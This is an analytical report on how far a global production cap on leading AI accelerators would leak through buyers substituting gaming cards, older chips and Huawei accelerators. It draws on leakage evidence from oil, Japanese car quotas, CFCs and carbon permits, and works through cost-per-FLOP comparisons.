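# Substitution toward uncapped hardware when leading AI chips are scarce

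## What a cap on AI chips would cover and what it would leave out

A cap on AI chips would be an international limit on how many of the best AI processors the world's factories may make in a year. Suppose such a cap is in force and a laboratory wants 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the data-centre chip usually used as the field's standard of comparison, but they are too scarce to buy at a price it can afford. Shops still sell gaming cards, and the fastest of these, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has about a fifth of the H100's rated speed. About 4,700 of them would match the 1,000 H100s in rated speed.

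Uncapped hardware might deliver much less capacity in practice than on paper. The figure on paper ignores how quickly each card reads its own memory and how quickly the cards pass data to one another, which matter more for some jobs than for others. The larger the shortfall, the more of the cap's effect survives. If a cap removes ten million H100s' worth of capacity and buyers replace one million with hardware outside it, the leakage rate is 10 per cent and most of the cap's effect survives. At 60 per cent, buyers would replace six million and most of the effect would be lost. A wider cap would leak less, but it would also affect the market for ordinary computers.

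### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. "Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon (a die) or the finished package with several dies inside, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

The logic die does the computing. Beside it, stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the data and feed it to the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of short, densely packed copper paths. Factories cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so newer designs join several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Outside the package, links called the interconnect carry data between chips working on the same task.

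A gaming card has much the same kind of logic die as a data-centre AI chip, but its memory is cheaper and moves data more slowly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates this difference in memory to 2016, when Nvidia began to put HBM into its data-centre chips. Nvidia's desktop and workstation cards still use graphics memory (GDDR).

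That difference matters for a cap because HBM and advanced packaging are among the most concentrated parts of the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three producers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and finds no alternative of comparable scale to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for advanced packaging. Epoch AI also counts a small but growing Chinese supply of HBM. Inspectors who monitored only HBM production and advanced packaging could count most of the world's leading accelerators, but they would miss all gaming cards, which need neither HBM nor an interposer.

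A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. According to Epoch AI, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million. A designer limited to an older node can compensate by using more silicon, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

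### Speed on paper and speed in use

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many a chip does each second. A chip will typically handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so its rated FLOP/s can mislead unless it comes with the length of the numbers.

US export rules deal with this through total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers. One multiplication with its addition counts as two operations, and where different bit lengths give different results, the highest one applies. For the H100 the sum is short:

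990 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 15,840

Article II of the treaty drafted to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing capacity, by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, a Chinese accelerator made on an older process node, performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8,000, or about half an H100-equivalent.

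Performance density is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies made with non-planar (roughly, modern) transistors. The Ascend 950PR has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, which gives a density of about 10. A limit on TPP alone would let a maker split one fast chip into several small ones, each below the limit. A limit on density closes that gap because splitting the chip does not change its density.

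These are all rated speeds, and utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a real workload achieves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI beyond human ability, gives an example in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Sixteen H100s, computing with 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. At 25 per cent they would need about two weeks. The draft describes 50 per cent as realistic but optimistic, and that is for H100s with good links between them.

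Utilisation tends to fall furthest in training, which means making a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The chips in a training run all work on the same model, so they must keep exchanging results, and they compute nothing while they wait for data. Inference, which means running the finished model, needs much less traffic between chips. The MIRI draft suggests low-bandwidth cables as a safeguard because, with the methods of 2025, chips on slow links could run models but not train them. Research is already weakening that safeguard. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on AI computing, cites work at Google DeepMind that trained comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

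Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt, and arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do this. In decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and rereads the model's weights for each piece, so its speed is limited mainly by memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its own memory per second. A chip with slow arithmetic but high memory bandwidth can therefore run finished models reasonably well even if it is poor for training them.

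### Five kinds of hardware outside the cap

The hardware that a cap might leave free falls into five kinds. The H100 stands in the first row for comparison.

| Kind | Typical model | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped accelerator | Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 990 at 16 bits | Limited by the cap |
| Older accelerators | Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 312 at 16 bits | Fixed stock, shrinking as chips fail |
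| Gaming and workstation cards | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | about 210 at 16 bits | Can grow |
| Refitted cards | Nvidia RTX 4090 with doubled memory | 48 GB | 1.0 TB/s | about 165 at 16 bits | Grows only by using up ordinary cards |
| Desktop computers with large shared memory | Apple M5 Max | up to 128 GB | 0.6 TB/s | about 18 at 32 bits | Can grow |
| New chips on older nodes | Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2,000 at 4 bits | Can grow, within the limits of Chinese factories |

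The speeds are not directly comparable because they are for different bit lengths. Apple's figure is also the least certain. In *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, tzakharko measured an iPhone chip and extrapolated to the larger one. The figure covers ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and excludes Apple's faster matrix units for AI, so it understates the machine's speed on AI models.

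Memory varies less than speed across these machines and chips. The Apple machine has more memory than an H100. A gaming card refitted with extra memory has more than half as much as an H100, but its processor is no faster than before. A buyer who needs to fit a large model into memory will rank the options differently from one who needs processing speed.

Supply matters as much as performance. A limit on production doesn't affect existing chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI's count, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Used accelerators can be resold and run for longer hours, but no factory will make more of the older models, and the MIRI draft puts the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. Makers of gaming cards, by contrast, can respond to a higher price by producing more, perhaps in factories that the cap has left with spare capacity.

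The last row is an uneasy fit because Huawei sells the 950PR as an AI chip, and its TPP of 8,000 would put it under many conceivable caps. It would escape a cap only if the cap exempts its process node, covers only chips with a component the 950PR lacks, or does not bind China.

### What the proposals count as an AI chip

No global cap on production exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that international proposals on computing power were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include production caps. The "pause button" proposal lists limits on chip production among the rules governments would have to set. Under the MIRI draft, an executive council "may" limit the annual output of AI chips to a level that would replace ageing ones and allow modest expansion.

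A cap on AI chips has to define which chips count, and the texts differ on this. The MIRI draft leaves the exact definition to an annex, but says that current AI chips can be recognised by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication units, among other features. Under the draft, advanced chips that are not AI chips could move freely between member countries. A strict HBM criterion would leave out gaming cards. It would also leave out the Ascend 950PR, a purpose-built AI accelerator, because Huawei is short of HBM and appears to have given the chip something closer to the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. The HBM criterion is therefore too narrow on its own.

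The treaty text that accompanies the book goes further. The definition in its *Article II* covers GPUs, a category that includes gaming cards, and "may also include" hardware made for other purposes if users can effectively repurpose it. Under that definition, the cap could cover most of the hardware in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only accelerators in their analysis. They exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leave to later research whether those could be used to break an agreement.

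The line is drawn high partly to spare households. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that its thresholds should leave out most household and personal use, and puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That gap protects a hobbyist with one machine, but a company with enough money, floor space and electricity could make up a factor of five by running more consumer machines.

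*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting chip factories to confirm either that they make no more than a set number of chips or that they make only authorised designs. Unlike a numerical limit, a list of authorised designs would bring every new product to the regulator's attention, including one that its maker calls a gaming card. Even a complete ban on new AI chips, which the MIRI draft discusses as a fallback, would need the same definition of an AI chip, because inspectors would have to check that factories were making only non-AI chips.

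### The US limits on China as a precedent

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This is the closest precedent for a cap because the government set numerical limits on chips and kept them in place, with revisions, long enough for makers and buyers to react. As issued in October 2023, the rule also had a consumer exemption, which covered chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres and had a TPP below 4,800.

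The precedent differs from a global cap in at least three ways, the most basic being that it restricts where chips can go rather than how many are made. The rules name other countries too, but China is the large market among them, and nobody limits how many chips Nvidia may make for everyone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, a later relative of the H100. Shipments of a product to China and Macau must stay within half of the number shipped to American customers, so the limit for China rises as American shipments do. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported a draft rule that would require American permission for nearly all exports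 of accelerators, though it might change or never be issued. That rule would also control who receives chips without limiting the total.

When Chinese firms buy gaming cards or used accelerators, most of their rivals in the world market can still order the best chips. Under a global cap, those rivals would be bidding for the same hardware. China's experience may therefore make substitutes look cheaper and more plentiful than they would be under a cap.

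Chipmakers may also design new products for the restricted market. Nvidia's A800 and H800 were nearly identical to the restricted A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. When a later rule blocked those too, the company sold the H20, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as designed mainly for export. A global cap based on a performance threshold would create a worldwide market for chips just below the threshold, while a cap that allowed only authorised designs could exclude them.

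Chinese users have kept some access to the restricted chips themselves. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that export limits do not stop a firm from renting accelerators in a data centre abroad, and Ansari points out that the controls include no way to detect resale through third countries or the pooling of weaker chips. The extent of smuggling is in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that there is "no evidence" of diversion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, rejects this, pointing to Nvidia chips in Chinese military systems. Epoch AI includes smuggled memory in its estimate of Huawei's output.

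Under a global cap, any smuggled or rented accelerator would come out of a fixed total, so one user's gain would be another's loss. Buyers in China could draw on a growing supply elsewhere, which eased the pressure on them to make do with weaker hardware. In this respect, their experience probably understates how hard buyers would look for substitutes under a global cap.

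## What price theory predicts when only the best chips are capped

A cap on accelerators would push up their price until some buyers gave up and others found substitutes. How much capacity the substitutes restore depends on the price at which buyers start to switch and on how much more uncapped hardware the world can then supply. Economists have studied both factors in the markets for cars, oil and carbon permits, where governments limited one part of the trade but not the rest.

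### When a buyer switches

Buyers care about the cost of running a job rather than the price of the chip, so they switch to uncapped hardware when a unit of useful work costs less on it than on the capped chip.

Some invented numbers show how it works. A gaming card rents for $1.50 an hour. In training, where slow links hold it back, it does 0.25 of a capped chip's useful work, and in inference it does 0.6. The capped chip's rent at which the two cost the same is then:

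inference: $1.50 ÷ 0.6 = $2.50 an hour

training: $1.50 ÷ 0.25 = $6.00 an hour

If a capped chip rents for less than $2.50 an hour, nobody switches. Between $2.50 and $6.00, it pays to run models on cards but keep training on capped chips. Above $6.00, training moves to cards too. (SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for H100s reached $2.35 an hour in March 2026, but the card here is hypothetical, so the closeness of that price to $2.50 has no significance.) The card's rent has to include electricity, space and the engineers' time spent adapting software. A job that cannot run on the card, perhaps because the model does not fit in its memory, stays on the capped chip at any price.

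The card's own rent will rise above $1.50 once inference customers arrive. If they bid it up to $2.10, the switching points rise to $3.50 for inference and $8.40 for training. Early switchers therefore make switching more expensive for others, unless makers supply more cards.

Cards that train badly can still add a lot to training capacity if they take over inference from capped chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 capped chips and uses half of them to run finished models. About 830 cards could take over that work and free 500 capped chips for training. The company would need 2,000 cards to get the same amount of training from them directly. A card's inference performance therefore also affects training capacity, until there is no inference left to move.

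### The leakage rate as a formula

The leakage rate compares the AI work done on uncapped hardware in two worlds, one with the cap and one without:

leakage rate = (work on uncapped hardware with the cap − work on it without the cap) ÷ capacity removed by the cap

Suppose uncapped hardware would supply two million H100-equivalents of AI capacity without the cap and three million with it. If the cap removes ten million, the leakage rate is 10 per cent rather than 30, because only one million of the three million is a response to the cap.

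The cap can increase AI capacity without increasing factory output. If it leads a laboratory to outbid a gamer for a graphics card, AI capacity grows even though the number of cards stays the same. The same is true if it leads an owner to keep an old accelerator that would otherwise have been scrapped. The denominator should count only the capacity that the cap removes. A cap of ten million chips removes nothing in a year when makers could have produced only nine million. H100-equivalents measure rated speed, so the extra million H100-equivalents must also be converted into useful work. If that hardware runs at half the H100's utilisation, leakage falls to 5 per cent.

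Nobody can observe the world without the cap, so economists estimate leakage from how strongly supply and demand respond to price. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives the standard result for oil. The result uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price rises by 1 per cent.

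L = η ÷ (η − ε)

Here η is the elasticity of supply and ε the elasticity of demand, which is negative because buyers want less at a higher price. When one barrel leaves the market, the price rises until the extra oil that other producers pump and the oil that consumers give up add up to that barrel. Each side's share is proportional to the size of its elasticity, and L is the producers' share. L is zero if other producers cannot respond at all, and 50 per cent if both sides respond equally strongly. It reaches 100 per cent only if consumers insist on the same quantity at any price, or if producers will supply any quantity at the current price, and Prest and colleagues consider neither plausible. In their central estimates, removing a barrel lowers emissions by 40 to 50 per cent of what that barrel would have caused.

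In the formula, η is the average supply elasticity across all suppliers, weighted by market share. Capped chips contribute zero because their makers are not allowed to produce more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that uncapped hardware does a tenth of the world's AI work and has a supply elasticity of 2. The average is then 0.2, and with a demand elasticity of −0.5, the leakage rate is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 29 per cent. If the supply of uncapped hardware responds only a quarter as strongly in the first year, leakage that year is 9 per cent.

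The formula is exact only for small cuts. A cap that removed half of the world's new accelerators would push prices well outside the range where anyone has measured these elasticities, and the share of uncapped hardware would grow as prices rose.

### How fast uncapped supply can grow

When prices rise, owners can run the fixed stock of older accelerators for more hours and retire it later, but that gain ends once every working chip runs around the clock. The stock may already be at that limit. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis from the American think tank IFP, reports that Nvidia executives describe much of the company's six-year-old generation as sold out in the cloud.

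New hardware needs factory space, which takes years to build. IFP reports that SK Hynix and Micron were building new HBM plants in early 2026, with mass production unlikely before 2027. In November 2025 customers wanted three times as many of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers as the company could make.

Uncapped cards also share inputs with accelerators. They need wafers from similar production lines, and their graphics memory competes with HBM for the same memory makers' capacity. During the shortage, Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new gaming cards for 2026, which would be the first year without any in nearly 30 years. IFP expected the output of some existing cards to be cut by 30 to 40 per cent so that the memory could go to AI chips. So without a cap, strong demand for AI computation reduced the supply of the most obvious substitute.

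Evidence from oil suggests that producers outside a restriction offset more of it as time passes. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) studied 84 changes in production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Companies kept pumping existing conventional wells at the same rate, but cut exploration by 2.6 per cent for each percentage point of added tax. The paper also modelled a surcharge of 20 percentage points imposed only by the rich countries of the OECD. In the model, producers elsewhere offset 16 to 37 per cent of the resulting reduction in the first five years, and 58 to 82 per cent by the end of the century, when new fields had opened.

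This is probably the closest parallel to a cap on production, but oil from a new field does the same job as the oil it replaces, while a gaming card does not do the same job as a leading AI chip. Uncapped supply should therefore offset less of a cap on chips than of a cap on oil. Firms might also hesitate to build plants for uncapped hardware if they thought regulators would soon cap it too.

### Wafers and memory that a cap would free

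A cap would also tend to increase the supply of uncapped cards. Factories that could no longer turn wafers into accelerators would have spare capacity, which is expensive to leave idle. Their owners would look for something else to make, and the cards that laboratories were suddenly eager to buy would be an attractive choice.

Equipment would be little obstacle. TSMC's processes from 5 to 3 nanometres share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, according to IFP, and the company already moves capacity between them. IFP also cites an estimate that AI will use about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027, so a tight cap could free a large part of the world's most advanced production. Some memory capacity would become available too, because HBM is made of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and graphics memory is another kind of DRAM.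 The advanced packaging lines, however, would be useless for gaming cards.

If a wafer yields as many uncapped cards as capped chips, the freed wafers could restore at most 25 per cent of the lost training work and 60 per cent of the lost inference work, based on the invented ratios from the switching example. The actual shares would be lower because other customers would also bid for the wafers, including Apple and Qualcomm, which together brought in about a third of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

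Makers get less computing performance from the same memory when they put it into a weaker chip. Nvidia's H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its newer B200 has eight. IFP calculates that the stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s, which together would have 1.7 times the total processing performance of the H200s. If a cap covered the B200 but not the H200, and memory were the only bottleneck, makers could therefore recover about 59 per cent of the lost rated performance by putting the same stacks into H200s.

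The oil formula leaves this effect out because it assumes that closing one field does not make it cheaper to pump from another. Ahlvik and colleagues found no evidence that companies responded to taxes by shifting their activity between countries. Chip factories are different because the same machines can make both capped and uncapped products. A cap would both raise demand for uncapped hardware and make it easier to supply, so elasticities measured before the cap would probably give too low a leakage rate. The strength of the effect has to be inferred, because inputs moved from gaming cards to accelerators during the 2026 shortage but nobody has yet seen them move back.

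### Chips designed to fit the limit

A cap that applies only above a performance threshold makes a small difference in performance worth a lot of money. Suppose the cap covers every chip that scores 100 or more on some scale, and permission to make one such chip is worth $20,000. A maker whose design scores 101 could pay for permission, but most makers would instead slow the chip by 2 per cent and sell as many as their factories can make.

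Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers did much the same with American fuel-economy rules, adjusting their cars' ratings just enough to qualify for a lower tax or a better label. Nvidia's H800 is the best-known case in chips, and it was on the market for nearly seven months, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic about thresholds, because the revised rule of October 2023 appears to have covered the relevant chips and left smuggling as the main way around it. But the H20, another chip designed around the limit, came out after that revision.

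Chip designers hold back whichever features the cap measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests setting the threshold by compute density, memory bandwidth or results on AI benchmarks. If only compute density were limited, a chipmaker could still add as much memory bandwidth as it liked and sell an excellent chip for inference.

Above the threshold, the incentive is reversed. If the cap counts chips, a permit is worth the same whichever chip the maker uses it for, so scarcity adds the same amount to the price of each. If it adds $10,000 to a $10,000 chip and a $30,000 chip, they sell for $20,000 and $40,000. The better chip then costs twice as much as the other instead of three times as much, so buyers move towards it. A cap on the number of chips would therefore cut computing power by a smaller proportion than it cuts the number of chips. A cap on H100-equivalents would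 prevent this shift towards faster chips, but not a shift towards chips that are better in ways the cap doesn't count.

### Japanese cars

Japan's limit on car exports to the United States produced this shift. In May 1981 the Japanese government agreed to hold its main car exports to 1.68 million for the year to March 1982. Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, compared the prices and features of 22 Japanese models before and after. The Japanese models' average price rose by 19.8 per cent between 1980 and 1981. Prices of small American cars rose by 11.4 per cent, which Feenstra treated as the industry's general inflation, leaving 8.4 points as the effect of the limit. About two-thirds of that, 5.3 points, reflected better cars, with more horsepower or with air conditioning as standard. The other 3.1 points were a plain price rise.

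*Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988), a follow-up covering 1979 to 1985, also supports the theory. It reports that Japanese cars improved substantially under the quota, while the evidence for compact trucks, which faced a 25 per cent tariff instead, was ambiguous. Such a tariff raises all prices in proportion, so it gives buyers no new reason to prefer the better model.

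The 1984 paper also in effect estimates leakage. If demand for Japanese cars had an elasticity of 2, the limit kept out about 220,000 of them and American factories built 53,000 more cars, or 24 per cent of the number lost. With an elasticity of 5, which Feenstra thought relevant to periods of more than a year, the figures were 390,000 and 212,000, or 54 per cent. These figures were calculated rather than observed, and they assume that buyers spent a fixed total on Japanese and American cars.

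Cars are a poor comparison because few families would replace one good car with four poor ones, whereas a laboratory can sometimes split a job among four weak chips. American carmakers also had about 200,000 workers on indefinite layoff, so they could expand immediately. Chip factories had no such spare capacity in 2026, though a cap would create some.

### Refrigerants

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first limited CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and sprays that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Its initial measures included a 50 per cent cut in CFC production, according to NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency. HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, remained uncapped, and governments encouraged their use as temporary replacements. NOAA's *What are hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs)?* attributes the rise in their atmospheric concentration to this substitution. Controls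 on HCFC production in developed countries began with an amendment in 1992. Another amendment in 2016 added limits on HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate.

Even so, little of the ozone damage came back. Seidel, Ye and colleagues (2016), in *Not-in-Kind Alternatives to High Global Warming HFCs*, estimate that by 1997 HCFCs had taken over about 12 per cent of former CFC uses in developed countries and HFCs about 8 per cent. The other 80 per cent had gone to options outside this family of chemicals, such as water-based cleaning. The US Environmental Protection Agency rates the ozone damage of HCFCs at 0.01 to 0.1, on a scale where the main CFCs score around 1. If each use needed about as much chemical as before, HCFCs restored at most 1.2 per cent of the damage.

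Substitution would weaken a cap on chips more than it weakened the limits on CFCs. A card that does a quarter of an accelerator's training work preserves more of what a regulator wants to limit than a chemical that does a tenth of the harm. Computation also has no equivalent of water-based cleaning, though more efficient training methods might play some of the same part. The later limit on HCFCs may be the more useful precedent, because it kept the substitutes legal but counted them toward a cap. According to *HCFC Phaseout Schedule*, developed countries' consumption cap equalled their 1989 use of HCFCs plus 2.8 per cent of their 1989 use of CFCs, with each chemical weighted by its ozone damage.

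### Carbon

The largest collection of leakage estimates comes from research on carbon permits. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, pooled 25 modelling studies and found rates from −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27. (A negative rate means emissions outside the scheme also fell, for instance because clean technology spread.) The estimated rate was almost 5 percentage points lower for every additional 10 per cent of world emissions a scheme covered. In one study they review, leakage through lost trade would drop from 28 per cent to 3 if China joined the European Union's efforts.

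The average of 27 per cent does not carry over to chips. Carbon emissions leak from countries with a limit to countries without one, while a truly global chip cap would shift demand from capped products to uncapped ones. Prices can also respond differently. When some countries burn less fuel, it becomes cheaper for everyone else, whereas a cap on chip production would make accelerators more expensive everywhere. The finding on coverage is easier to transfer, because a broader limit leaves fewer uncapped alternatives.

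The observed effects at first look milder than those in the models. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on international trade in goods, although most of the studies behind that finding cover the early years of the European scheme, when governments gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. They did find that firms shifted investment to places outside the schemes. The counterpart for chips would be a new production line for uncapped cards or memory, which would take years to bring products to market.

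## The cost of usable training computation on each kind of hardware

Prices in late 2026 are far from the point where buyers would switch to uncapped hardware for training. A large run costs about five times as much on gaming cards as on Nvidia's B300, one of its leading accelerators, if the cards achieve half the B300's utilisation. The B300's price would have to rise about eightfold before the cards became cheaper to train on. If the cards matched the B300's utilisation and sold at their launch price, its price would have to rise two and a half times.

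### The formula

The cost of a useful operation is everything a chip costs over its life, divided by all the useful work it does:

cost per useful FLOP = (purchase + networking + hosting + electricity) ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × hours of use × 3,600)

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds, because rated speed is measured per second. Purchase is the price of the chip or card alone. Networking includes the chip's share of the server that holds it, as well as the cables and switches that connect the servers. Hosting covers the building, cooling equipment and staff, and data centres usually charge for it by the kilowatt. A chip that draws more power therefore costs more in both hosting and electricity.

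Hours of use and utilisation are easy to confuse. Time spent idle between jobs or waiting for a repair reduces a chip's hours of use, while time spent waiting for data during a job reduces its utilisation.

Rated speeds are comparable only if they are for the same kind of arithmetic, and advertised figures often are not. Nvidia's product page for its gaming card, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. In a datasheet footnote for a related workstation card, the RTX Pro 5000, Nvidia (2026) explains that that card's figure is for 4-bit numbers "with sparsity", a shortcut that works only if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. Without the shortcut, and in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth of the advertised figure. Comparing 3,352 with the H100's 990 would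 make the RTX 5090 seem more than three times as fast.

### A B300 and a gaming card

The prices in this example are real, but most of the other inputs are assumptions. Each chip lasts four years and runs 80 per cent of the time, which gives 28,000 hours. Electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Hosting costs $150 a month per kilowatt, or $7,200 over four years. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling add 50 per cent to the chip's own power draw. The example excludes interest and resale value.

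Epoch AI estimates that a B300 costs roughly $40,000. Each chip's share of the server and a fast network adds an assumed $15,000. The chip draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, or 2.1 with overhead, so hosting costs $15,120 and electricity $4,704.

B300: $40,000 + $15,000 + $15,120 + $4,704 = $74,824

The cheapest air-cooled RTX 5090 listed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* cost $6,599 in mid-November 2026. A plain server and ordinary network cables add an assumed $2,500 per card. The card draws 575 watts, or about 860 watts with overhead.

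RTX 5090: $6,600 + $2,500 + $6,192 + $1,926 = $17,218

The gaming card costs less than a quarter as much to own and run, but it also does far less work. The B300's rated speed at 16 bits is about 2,250 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 900 trillion of those are useful, which adds up to 9.07 × 10²² FLOP over 28,000 hours. The gaming card, at an assumed 20 per cent, does 42 trillion useful operations per second and 4.23 × 10²¹ FLOP in its life. For a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the costs are then:

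B300: $74,824 ÷ (9.07 × 10²²) × 10²⁴ = $0.82 million

RTX 5090: $17,218 ÷ (4.23 × 10²¹) × 10²⁴ = $4.07 million

The buyer of gaming cards pays 4.9 times as much. Equal utilisation would halve the difference, to about 2.5 times.

### Six chips compared

The same calculation works for the other candidates, though some of the inputs are less certain. The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card that Chinese firms can still buy. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) gives a bulk price of about $11,400. Huawei's Ascend 950DT shares its logic dies with the 950PR but has faster memory. It has no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000. The H100 and A100 prices are even rougher assumptions because both chips sell largely second-hand.

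| Hardware | Price | Speed per $1,000 (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) | Assumed utilisation | Four-year cost | Cost of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $40,000 | 56 | 200 | 40% | $74,800 | $0.82 million |
| H100 | $25,000 (assumed) | 40 | 134 | 40% | $44,900 | $1.13 million |
| A100 | $10,000 (assumed) | 31 | 200 | 40% | $20,700 | $1.64 million |
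| Ascend 950DT | $20,000 (assumed) | 25 | 200 | 30% | $37,900 | $2.51 million |
| RTX 5090 | $6,600 | 32 | 272 | 20% | $17,200 | $4.07 million |
| RTX Pro 5500 | $11,400 | 18 | 123 | 25% | $22,400 | $4.23 million |

Each chip's share of server and network costs is $10,000 for the H100, $5,000 for the A100, $8,000 for the 950DT and $2,500 for the RTX Pro 5500. The chips alone draw 700 watts for the H100, 400 for the A100, 600 for the RTX Pro 5500 and an assumed 700 for the 950DT.

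Rental prices offer a rough check on the H100 row. Its four-year cost comes to $1.60 per hour of use, while one-year rental contracts cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. A cloud company has to cover interest, unsold hours and profit from the difference, so the assumptions are at least about the right size, though they could easily be wrong by a third for any one chip.

Training on the RTX Pro 5500 may cost less than the table shows. The table lists it at the same speed as the RTX 5090 because, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*, both have the same number of working processor units. But Nvidia slows down some kinds of AI arithmetic on its gaming cards, and has mostly not done so on its earlier workstation cards. If the RTX Pro 5500 is also exempt, its 16-bit speed could be twice the listed figure and the run would cost $2.1 million, less than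 on the Ascend.

How far Huawei's 950DT trails Nvidia's B300 per dollar depends on the measure. In Epoch AI's comparison on 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 delivers 0.34 trillion operations per second per dollar, 3.4 times the 950DT's 0.10. At 16 bits the ratio falls to about 2.2, because Nvidia built the B300 to gain more speed from shorter numbers than Huawei's chip does. The two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, at 0.2 gigabytes per second, which helps Huawei more in inference than in training. Epoch AI also expects the gap in real use to be wider than the rated figures, because Nvidia's software is more mature. The lower utilisation for Huawei in the table is a guess at the size of that effect.

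The A100, released in 2020, also matches the B300 on bandwidth per dollar, though only at its assumed price. Long-run trends make such a result likely. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years up to 2025, while release prices took about five years to double. Speed per dollar therefore doubled about every two years. Memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so bandwidth per dollar took roughly a decade to double. As a result, old chips fall behind much faster in training than in work limited by memory bandwidth.

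Someone who already owns A100s has paid for the chips, servers and network, so only hosting and electricity remain. These cost about $0.45 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the full cost of the same computation on new B300s. It therefore makes sense to keep old accelerators running even when they would not be worth buying.

### What happened to the gaming card's discount

Gaming cards used to look like a cheap source of training computation. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that high-end gaming cards were three to six times cheaper than data-centre chips per theoretical FLOP. The institute also expected data-centre chips to be about three times faster at training large models in 2025. Since a gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip, it would still have given more than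 three times as much training per dollar of purchase price.

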